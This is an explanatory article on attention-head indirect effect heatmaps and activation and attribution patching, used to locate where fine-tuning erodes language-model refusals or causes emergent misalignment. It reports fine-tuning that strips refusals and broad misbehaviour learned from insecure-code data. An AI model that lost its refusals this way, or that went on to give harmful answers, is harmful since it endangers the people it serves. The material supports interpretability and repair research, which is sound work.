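# Attention-Head Indirect Effect Heatmaps for Locating Fine-Tuning Damage to Safety

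## What is a head heatmap, and what damage is it meant to find?

An attention-head indirect effect heatmap is a grid that shows how much each attention head in a language model contributes to some behaviour. Each row is a layer, and each cell in the row is one of that layer's heads. To fill a cell, a researcher changes only that head's output, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the model's answer changes. The cell's colour shows the size and direction of the change. In safety work, the change is usually towards or away from refusing a harmful request or giving harmful advice.

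Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can weaken the model's refusals. It can also make the model give harmful answers on subjects the new examples didn't cover. Only some of the changes to the model's several billion parameters cause this damage, and a head heatmap is an attempt to narrow the search for them. Researchers have only recently used heatmaps on this problem. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and several of the main results appear in preprints or forum posts.

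### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It produces an answer by repeating this prediction one token at a time. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which starts as a stored representation of the token. Every layer then adds something to the vector, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

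Attention heads move most of the information between positions, and each layer has a dozen or several dozen of them running in parallel. A head first multiplies the residual stream at each position by a matrix, which gives a short "value" vector. For each position, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The head computes these weights, called the attention pattern, afresh for every prompt. Finally, another matrix, the output projection, turns the average into a vector as long as the residual stream, and the head adds this vector to the stream. If a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, some head may carry information from the word "weapon" to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the first word of its answer.

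Each layer also has an MLP, a feed-forward block that processes each position separately (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). An MLP can transform the information that heads have moved to a position, but it cannot move information in from other positions.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes in full. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely. A difference between logits is therefore a convenient measure of refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest logit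 among a set of refusal tokens at the start of the answer and subtracts the highest logit among a set of compliance tokens. The result, called the refusal margin, is positive when the top refusal token is more likely than the top compliance token. If changing one head takes the margin from 3 to 1, that head's cell records a drop of 2.

What makes it possible to change one head and nothing else is that the contributions to the stream simply add up. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the stream at the last token position after layer $l$ as

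$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_l + \sum_j a_{l,j}$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the stream as the previous layer left it, $\mathrm{MLP}_l$ is the output of the layer's MLP, and $a_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ after its projection. Program code usually hides the last term, because it joins the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the joined vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head, and adding up the products, gives the same numbers. So a researcher can take out one $a_{l,j}$, put another vector in its place, and leave the other heads of that layer exactly as they were.

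Every later component then works on the altered stream, including, in most models, the MLP of the same layer, which takes its input after the heads have added their outputs. A head therefore influences the answer both by contributing directly to the logits and by changing what later heads and MLPs compute. The indirect effect includes both influences. It is the change in the output measure when only this head takes its value from another run. The word "indirect" comes from causal mediation analysis, where it means the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, here the head.

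The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers and 28 heads per layer for Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model common in this research, so its map has 784 cells. The 28 heads in a layer share four sets of keys and values, but each has its own attention pattern and its own block of the output matrix, so each gets its own cell. Todd and colleagues' map of GPT-J, an older model with 28 layers of 16 heads, gives an idea of what a clear result looks like. They were looking for the heads that carry information about which task a set of worked examples demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. They outlined the ten strongest of the 448 cells, which cluster in the early-middle layers.

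The heatmap has no cells for the MLPs. Todd and colleagues left them out because they wanted to follow how attention heads move information between positions. That was reasonable for their question, but it is riskier for studying fine-tuning, which often changes the MLPs as well, so the heatmap may miss some of the damage.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that a chosen set of answers becomes more probable. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the original model, and training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

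$$-\sum_i \log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt (the standing instructions), $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the wanted answer. The sum runs only over the new examples. Nothing in it rewards the model for keeping a refusal that it gave before, so if a change that helps with the new examples also disturbs refusals, nothing in the procedure prevents it.

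In full fine-tuning, $\Delta\theta$ may include changes to every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix, formed by multiplying a tall thin matrix by a short wide one. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank (the thin dimension) of 32, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) used rank 32 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with additions to both the attention and the MLP matrices. Because the original weights are frozen, removing the additions restores the original model, which makes it easy to compare the two.

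Loss of refusal is the damage that researchers have studied for longer. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and researchers measure how often this fails with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely according to a judge, usually another language model. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few openly harmful examples largely removed the refusals of Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that the model forgets its earlier safety training or that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, but do not decide between them. Even so, the effect of harmless data can be large. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca raised the attack success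 rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%.

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears across unrelated topics after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on assistant answers containing code with security holes, and the models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts. Secure code did not have this effect, nor did insecure code presented as educational. Later researchers got similar results with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Haseeb and Tahir trained their models on these three datasets.

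These failures need different measures. A refusal tends to show in the opening words, so the refusal margin can detect it. Bad financial advice has no characteristic first word, so Haseeb and Tahir look for a direction in the residual stream that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, averaged over whole answers, and colour each head by how far it pushes the stream in that direction. A map made with one measure is poor evidence about the other failure, even in the same model.

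### Other grids that look the same

Several other measurements also give one number per head, and at a glance their plots look much like an indirect effect map. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) has two such sets of grids for the same six models. Each cell in the first set shows how far a difference between logits falls when the researchers remove that head, while each cell in the second shows only how much weight the head's attention pattern puts on a particular earlier position. For Qwen2.5-7B, the removal grid has a single bright band at layer 0, while the attention grid is brightest around the middle of the network. The two sets use different tasks, so the choice of measurement may not explain the whole mismatch, but a reader who confused the two grids would look in the wrong layers.

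In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that attention plots are useful for generating hypotheses, which an intervention then has to test. They draw on several earlier findings. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could give the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes ruined the result. Voita and colleagues found that heads with strong attention to neighbouring tokens were among the least important when removed, and that some heads with weaker attention were essential for rare words. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) selects candidate refusal heads by how strongly they attend to an empty reasoning section when the input is harmful, then intervenes on them to test whether refusal depends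 on them.

A different difficulty arises with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, for instance to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training one per head and plotting the accuracies shows where that information is available, which may well include heads whose output plays no part in refusing. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) has a subtler version of this problem. It feeds each head's contribution, on its own, to a probe for refusal, and colours the head red if it pushes towards refusal and blue if it pushes away. The paper describes this as assessing causal impact, which seems too strong. The rest of the network has not been run on a changed value at that stage, so the score measures the probe's response to the head, and the model's own response may differ. The paper's separate experiment, which removes the heads that suppress refusal, is better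 evidence of causal impact.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) is more cautious about a related score, which measures how closely a head's output aligns with a direction linked to refusal. In all three models, removing the top five heads reduced the model's projection onto that direction more than removing random heads did, but the paper does not claim to have found a complete causal circuit.

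A heatmap can also show how much each head's weights changed, which is found by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. This takes little compute because it needs no prompts, but for the same reason it is weak evidence about behaviour. A large change may be in a direction that nothing later in the network responds to. A head whose own weights never changed can still act differently after fine-tuning, because its input from earlier layers is different. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about the curvature of the loss, a more refined quantity computed from the weights' gradients. It shows where fine-tuning changed the model but not what the model computes when it answers a harmful prompt, so they intervene on activations to study that.

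An indirect effect map shows how the output changed when someone altered a head, which attention, probe and weight-change grids do not show. The colours have no fixed meaning, so readers need to check each map's legend. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, red marks components that make performance worse when the researchers patch them in. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, red marks heads that favour refusal.

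### What a repairer needs to know

Anyone repairing a fine-tuned model needs to know whether the damage is concentrated in a few attention heads. If a handful of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B accounted for most of the lost refusals, restoring those heads might bring the refusals back while preserving most of what else the model learned from fine-tuning. If hundreds of heads each contribute a little, or the damage is in the MLPs, restoring a few heads will not be enough. A heatmap that shows only small effects does not by itself prove that the damage is diffuse. Kadem and Zheng note that when two components do the same job, removing either one alone has a small effect but removing both has a large one.

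The brightest cell is an obvious candidate for repair, or for protection before the next round of fine-tuning, but the trouble may have begun elsewhere. A late head may only pass on what an altered earlier layer has added to the residual stream. Haseeb and Tahir caution that the layer where they take their measurements does not identify where the misalignment first arises. This may not matter much for repair, since a change at the late head could block the harm whichever layer produced it. It probably matters more for protecting a model in advance, because freezing a head's weights does little good if training can still alter the head's input.

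## How is the indirect effect of one head computed?

The calculation comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. For example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. If the aspirin also affects the disease, the drug works partly on its own and partly through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this framework to language models, with a change to the prompt as the treatment and a neuron or an attention head as the mediator. Models are easier to study this way than patients, because a researcher can rerun the same model on the same sentence, changing one thing each time, while nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

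### Total, direct and indirect effect

Vig and colleagues were studying gender bias. In their worked example, the model reads "The nurse said that" and gives the next word "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they change "nurse" to "man", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, which they call $y$:

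$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

This number covers every route by which the changed word can influence the answer. To find the share that passes through one component $z$, the researcher leaves the prompt as "The nurse said that" and gives $z$ alone the value it had when the model read "The man said that". The indirect effect is

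$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\; z = z(\text{man})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

Suppose the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21 when one neuron takes its "man" value. The neuron's indirect effect is then 0.5. For the direct effect, the prompt changes to "man" and $z$ keeps its "nurse" value. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, since a transformer is not a linear system.

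The he/she ratio is closely related to the refusal margin, because its logarithm is the difference between the two logits. Measured as a logit difference, the example goes from about −2.0 to about 2.6, a change of 4.5. Logit differences are easier to average because a few sentences with extreme ratios have less influence on the result. On sentences about 169 professions, the average total effect for the smallest standard GPT-2 model was 112 in ratio units.

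The nurse example comes from the neuron experiments. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" (which makes "she" the nurse) and "was screaming" (which makes her the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" in the prompt and recorded the attention weights. Then, in the "she" run, they gave one head at a time its weights from the "he" run, without intervening on anything else.

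So they replaced only the head's attention weights, and the value vectors that those weights combine still came from the original sentence. This matters for safety work because a head might attend to the same position in a harmful and a harmless prompt but copy different information from it, such as "bomb" in one case and "cake" in the other. Swapping its attention weights would then have no effect, whereas swapping its output would.

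Their heatmap for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, shows a few strong heads in the middle layers. To find how many heads were needed to reproduce the whole effect, they built a group by repeatedly adding the head that raised the joint effect most. Ten heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. A randomly initialised model showed no such pattern. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, and ten heads can match the full set partly because the others' effects offset each other. Across the models they compared, the sum of the single-head effects in the map was within 11.3% of the effect of changing all heads at once.

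### Replacing a head's output

Activation patching is now the usual name for replacing an internal value during one run with the value from another run. The run that supplies the value is the donor, and the run that receives it is the recipient. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, credit the technique to Vig and colleagues and note that researchers use many variants, with little agreement on the details. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

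The study of GPT-J by Todd and colleagues gives a recipe that patches head outputs. Their prompts contain worked examples of a task followed by a new query, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", where the right answer is "late". They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. For each task $t$ they recorded the output of head $j$ in layer $l$ at the last token position and averaged it over the set of prompts $P_t$:

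$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{l,j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{l,j}(p)$$

The donor value is therefore an average over many runs. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common, mainly the task, and mostly cancels out the details of particular words.

The recipient is a run on a spoiled prompt $\tilde{p}$, in which the researchers have shuffled the answers among the examples ("hot: short, tall: cold, early:"). The model can no longer work out the task reliably. They replace the output of one head with its average from the good prompts, let the rest of the network run, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ changes:

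$$\mathrm{IE}(a_{l,j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f\!\left(\tilde{p} \mid a_{l,j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{l,j}\right)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after reading $\tilde{p}$. If the right answer goes from 10% to 14%, the head's indirect effect on that prompt is 0.04. With $T$ tasks and $n_t$ spoiled prompts for task $t$, the average indirect effect is the mean over the prompts of each task, and then over the tasks:

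$$\mathrm{AIE}_{l,j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\mathrm{IE}(a_{l,j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,i})\right)$$

This is the number that sets the colour of one cell.

Todd and colleagues tested the brightest cells by taking the ten heads with the highest average indirect effect, summing their average outputs for a task, and adding the resulting vector to the residual stream at layer 9. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave 79.5% on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% with no examples, so selecting the heads helped more when the prompt had no examples.

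The accuracies cover only queries that the model had answered correctly when it saw ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The test also differs from the patching that produced the map, because it adds one combined vector at a single layer instead of replacing ten outputs in their own layers. It shows that the selected heads jointly carry enough information to set the task, but it doesn't confirm the value in any single cell. The researchers chose to use ten heads, and for larger models they increased this number with the total number of heads, using 20 for Llama 2 7B and 100 for Llama 2 70B.

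The method is still in use. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows it closely to locate heads, but then computes a separate vector for each prompt instead of an average.

### From refusal margins to one coloured cell

To apply the recipe to refusal within one model, a researcher needs pairs of prompts that differ in harmfulness and in as little else as possible, such as "How do I make a bomb at home?" and "How do I make a cake at home?". Close matching matters because patching only detects differences between the two runs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a model as many circuits, most of which are unrelated to the behaviour under study. Circuits that recognise English or handle a question's grammar do the same thing in both runs of a well-matched pair, so swapping their outputs changes nothing. If the harmful prompts are also longer or ruder than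 the harmless ones, the map will mix up heads that respond to length or rudeness with heads that respond to harm.

The harmful prompt $x^{+}$, which the model refuses, can serve as the donor, and the harmless prompt $x^{-}$, which it answers, as the recipient. With the refusal margin $m$ as the output measure and $N$ pairs, the cell for head $j$ in layer $l$ is

$$\mathrm{AIE}_{l,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[m\big(x_i^{-} \mid a_{l,j} := a_{l,j}(x_i^{+})\big) - m(x_i^{-})\Big]$$

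The following numbers are invented and show the calculation for one head and four pairs.

| Pair | Margin, harmful prompt | Margin, harmless prompt | Margin, harmless prompt with the head patched | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | −4.0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | −3.2 | −2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | −5.1 | −4.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | −2.7 | −1.3 | 1.4 |
| Average | 4.25 | −3.75 | −2.75 | 1.0 |

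The cell's value is 1.0, which is halfway to full red if the colour scale runs from white at 0 to full red at 2. The average gap between the harmful and harmless prompts is 8.0, so this head accounts for an eighth of it. Every patched margin is still negative, so the most likely first word is still a compliant one in all four cases. A cell can therefore be quite bright even when patching its head changes no answers.

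The margin may also rise because the patch disrupts the model's output. Nanda points out that when an output measure runs from a negative value to a positive one, such disruption brings it back to about zero, which looks like half of the full effect. A disruptive patch could therefore raise a margin of −4 without making refusal any more likely in practice. One way to check is to repeat the patch with a donor from a different harmless prompt. If the margin rises by as much as before, the head's response to harm is probably not the cause.

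Averaging can also hide a head's effect. If a head raises the margin by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero and its cell is blank. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observed components with a real effect on only one prompt, for instance because they responded to a particular name. Averaging over many prompts makes these components look unimportant. Similarly, a head that matters only for requests about poisons might disappear from a map made with fifty mixed requests. Keeping the separate values for each prompt, or drawing one map per type of request, requires no further runs.

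Researchers also choose the direction of the patch. Copying a head's output from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether that output is enough to push the model towards refusing. Copying from the harmless run into the harmful one tests whether refusal depends on the output being replaced. Nanda explains the difference with two cases. If a behaviour requires both head A and head B, inserting either one alone has no effect, but removing either one destroys the behaviour. If either head is enough by itself, inserting one produces the behaviour, and removing only one leaves it intact. Two correct maps of the same model can therefore disagree, so readers need to know which direction the researchers used.

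The last choice is where in the prompt to patch. Todd and colleagues patched at the last token position, where the model is about to produce its answer, so the paired prompts don't need to be the same length. But the map then leaves out heads that act earlier in the prompt. Nanda's main example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, and heads in layers 7 and 8 then move this information to the end of the sentence. A map of the last position would show the heads in layers 7 and 8 but not the ones that detect the repeat. Similarly, it might miss a head that detects the word "bomb" in the middle of a request.

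### What a full map costs

Each cell of the heatmap requires one patched run per pair of prompts. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads, so 50 pairs require 784 × 50 = 39,200 patched runs, plus 100 ordinary runs to record the donor values and the unpatched margins. Each run is short because the refusal margin depends only on the logits for the first token of the answer. At 20 runs a second, the whole computation would take about 33 minutes.

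A finer map requires many more runs. Patching each head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 3.9 million runs, or about 54 hours at the same speed. Patching every neuron separately is infeasible. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron values for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Using the attack success rate instead of the refusal margin would also add computation, because the model would have to write a full answer in each of the 39,200 runs and a judge would have to read them all.

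### The gradient shortcut

Attribution patching, which Nanda developed while working at Anthropic, estimates all the cells from a few runs. The idea is to treat the output measure as a function of one head's output and to approximate it by a straight line. Write $a$ for the head's output in the recipient run, $a'$ for its output in the donor run and $\delta = a' - a$ for the difference. For a small change,

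$$m(a + \delta) \approx m(a) + \delta \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The indirect effect is $m(a+\delta) - m(a)$, so the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken in the unpatched recipient run. It gives the rate at which the margin would change if each number in the head's output rose slightly. For a toy head whose output has only three numbers, let $\delta$ be (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and the gradient (3, 1, 2). The estimate is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2. If this were the head in the first row of the table, where patching gave 1.5, the estimate would be a fifth too low.

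Using the gradient takes less compute because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields the gradient for every head in one backward pass. Each pair of prompts then needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so each pair takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. The map above would take the equivalent of about 200 forward passes instead of roughly 39,200, a reduction of nearly 200 times. The reduction is much larger when every head at every position needs its own value, and Nanda estimates it at 30,000 times for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

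Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to the connections between components and reported that it found circuits better than existing automated methods. They also explained that it cannot work when a patch is measured, as some researchers do, by the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the unpatched model's. Before any patch, this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching gives zero for every component.

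The refusal margin avoids this problem but has a smaller one, because it uses the highest logit in each set of tokens and the gradient follows only the token that is highest before the patch. If "I" is the top refusal token and the patch would lift "Sorry" above it, the estimate misses the part of the rise that "Sorry" contributes. Averaging over the refusal tokens, or fixing one token in advance, avoids this but changes the measure slightly.

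### When the shortcut fails

The linear approximation is most accurate when the change is small. In tests on GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching came close to real patching for head outputs but did badly for the whole residual stream. This is encouraging for head maps, since one head's output is usually a small part of the stream. But the evidence came from one small model and one task, and Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them.

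The most serious known failure of the straight-line estimate occurs when attention is saturated. A head computes its attention weights by scoring each earlier position and putting the scores through a softmax. When one position scores far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and hardly responds to small changes in the scores. For example, if a head divides its attention between two positions with a score gap of 7, the weight on the favoured position is 0.999, and its slope with respect to the gap is only 0.0009. If the donor value changes the gap from 7 to −1, the weight falls to 0.27, a drop of 0.73. The straight-line estimate of that drop is 8 × 0.0009, or about 0.007, which is a hundred times too small. A component that switches another head's attention from one word to another can therefore look irrelevant.

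AtP\*, an improved version by Kramár and colleagues, corrects this for queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores. It computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient to approximate only what follows them. The extra work for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. On Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, this removed most of the cases in which attribution patching had missed an important attention component.

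Most head heatmaps, though, patch the head's output, where the correction does not apply. The output comes after the head's own softmax, so saturation can distort the estimate only in later heads. If patching a head in layer 10 changes the residual stream so that a head in layer 15 stops attending to the word "bomb", the linear approximation may miss this, and AtP\* does not recompute the later head's softmax.

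AtP\*'s other correction deals with cancellation. A head may push the margin up by 2.0 through its direct contribution to the logits and down by 1.8 through its influence on later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the influence on later layers by only 10%, the estimate becomes 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. A head whose two influences cancel in the ordinary estimate will get a larger estimate from some of these passes. They found less benefit when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. So neither part of AtP\* improves an averaged map of head outputs much, though the method is clearly better for other purposes.

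More recent work supports the concern about later layers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a preprint, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Curvature at the patched component itself turned out to be almost useless for predicting it. Their correction adds the next term of the approximation,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_2 = \delta \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

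where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the head's output. One more backward pass gives the new term without computing the whole matrix. If the new term is large compared with the original estimate, that is a warning that the estimate is unreliable. In GPT-2, a head that ranked 7th by real patching ranked only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The warning score flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

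Zhang and Wang's results for Llama-3.1-8B are the most relevant here, because researchers also use Llama models of this size to study refusal. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the sentence completion with two names, the error was 19.8%. The correction reduced it to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when they split the change into five steps. On a factual recall task, the error was 53.2%, and the five-step version reduced it only to 48.7%. They did not test refusal, and the paired prompts in both tasks differed very little. A harmful and a harmless request may differ in several words, which makes $\delta$ larger, so attribution patching could well do worse there.

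Averaging over more prompts does not reliably remove the errors. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that each component's error was consistent across prompts of the same task. Because of this consistency, researchers can correct the estimates for unmeasured components using only a few exact measurements. A few components also caused most of the error, and the preprint's method measures those exactly.

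Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter. The researcher ranks all components by the size of the estimate and then actually patches the top ones, which reveals any that only looked important. Components whose estimates are wrongly near zero are harder to find, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect still hidden among them. For a single map of 784 heads at the last position, patching every head is feasible and avoids the problem. The estimates are more useful when a researcher wants a value for every position, or a new map for each of many checkpoints saved during fine-tuning.

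## How is a fine-tuned model compared with the original, head by head?

A map made within one model shows which heads affect its refusals. To find what fine-tuning did to those heads, a researcher has to compare the original and fine-tuned models. One method is to map each model and subtract one map from the other. The other two methods use cross-model patching, in which both models read the same prompt and the researcher copies one head's output from the original model into the fine-tuned model, or the other way round. All three methods give a grid of layers by heads, but they can rank the same heads quite differently.

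### Three maps of the same damage

$m_O(x)$ and $m_F(x)$ are the refusal margins of the original and the fine-tuned model on prompt $x$, and $a^{O}_{l,j}(x)$ and $a^{F}_{l,j}(x)$ are the outputs of head $j$ in layer $l$ in the two models.

For the **subtracted map**, the researcher works inside each model $M$ separately. During the run on a harmful prompt $x^{+}$, the head receives the output that it had in the same model on a matching harmless prompt $x^{-}$. The indirect effect is the resulting fall in the margin, and the cell is the difference between the two models:

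$$\mathrm{IE}^{M}_{l,j} = m_M(x^{+}) - m_M\big(x^{+} \mid a_{l,j} := a^{M}_{l,j}(x^{-})\big), \qquad S_{l,j} = \mathrm{IE}^{O}_{l,j} - \mathrm{IE}^{F}_{l,j}$$

A positive cell means that the head contributed more to refusal before fine-tuning than after it.

For the **restoration map**, the researcher puts the original head's output into the fine-tuned model:

$$R_{l,j} = \frac{m_F\big(x^{+} \mid a_{l,j} := a^{O}_{l,j}(x^{+})\big) - m_F(x^{+})}{m_O(x^{+}) - m_F(x^{+})}$$

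This is the restoration score, the share of the gap between the two models that the patch closes.

For the **transfer map**, the fine-tuned head's output goes into the original model, and the cell is the share of the same gap closed from the other side:

$$T_{l,j} = \frac{m_O(x^{+}) - m_O\big(x^{+} \mid a_{l,j} := a^{F}_{l,j}(x^{+})\big)}{m_O(x^{+}) - m_F(x^{+})}$$

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. On a harmful prompt, the margin is +4 in the original model and −2 in the fine-tuned model, a gap of 6. In the original model, a late MLP adds 4 to the margin when it receives full signals from heads A, B and C, 2 if the signal from B or C is at half strength, and nothing if any of the three signals is missing. On a harmless prompt, A sends no signal, and B and C send theirs at half strength. Fine-tuning leaves A unchanged but removes the signals from B and C. It also makes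 head D, which used to do nothing, lower the margin by 2 on every prompt.

| Head | Effect of fine-tuning on its output | Subtracted map | Restoration map | Transfer map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 4 − 0 = 4 | −2 to −2, 0% | +4 to +4, 0% |
| B | Signal lost | 2 − 0 = 2 | −2 to −2, 0% | +4 to 0, 67% |
| C | Signal lost | 2 − 0 = 2 | −2 to −2, 0% | +4 to 0, 67% |
| D | Lowers every margin by 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −2 to 0, 33% | +4 to +2, 33% |

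The subtracted map is brightest at A, although A's output is the same in both models. A has lost its effect only because the MLP no longer receives the other two signals, so there is nothing in A to repair. The subtracted map is blank at D because D's new push is the same on harmful and harmless prompts, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. The restoration map is bright only at D. Restoring B alone does nothing while C's signal is missing, though restoring both would bring the margin to +2 and close 67% of the gap. The transfer map is brightest at B and C, because losing either one is enough to stop the MLP. The restoration scores add up to 33% and the transfer scores to 167%, so neither column can be read as shares of the damage.

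The two patching directions can disagree in real models too. In the preprint *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged the stored keys and values of earlier tokens between original and fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. This replaces what every head reads from those tokens, so it is a much larger intervention than patching one heatmap cell. The two directions agreed for most of the 12 fine-tuning tasks. When a model was fine-tuned to answer in German, for example, its keys and values made the original model answer in German, and the original model's keys and values largely stopped the fine-tuned model from doing so. Step-by-step reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. The fine-tuned keys and values were enough to produce it in the original model, but the fine-tuned model still reasoned step by step when given the original ones. One reason may be that the original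 Llama already reasoned this way fairly often.

The score is also unreliable when its denominator, the gap between the two models' margins, is small. If the gap on a prompt is only 0.1, a patch that moves the margin by 0.5 scores 500%, and a few such prompts can dominate an average. Haseeb and Tahir, who made a transfer map for emergent misalignment, left out prompts with a very small gap when they computed shares, and ranked the heads by raw change rather than by share. Dividing the average change by the average gap also avoids the problem.

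### Following the top heads through training

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared one map per model in a study of forgetting, *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned chat models on several tasks in a row and measured the effect on the models' other abilities. They located heads with Todd and colleagues' method, repeated the analysis after further stages of training, and compared the ten strongest heads without subtracting the maps cell by cell.

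In one example, Llama2-7b-chat was trained with LoRA on five summarisation tasks. Its top ten heads were all in layers 9 to 16 at the start. A few new heads entered the top ten during training, but the set changed slowly and the original heads remained important. The model's average score on four unrelated tests, with five worked examples in each prompt, still fell from 46.6 to 37.1.

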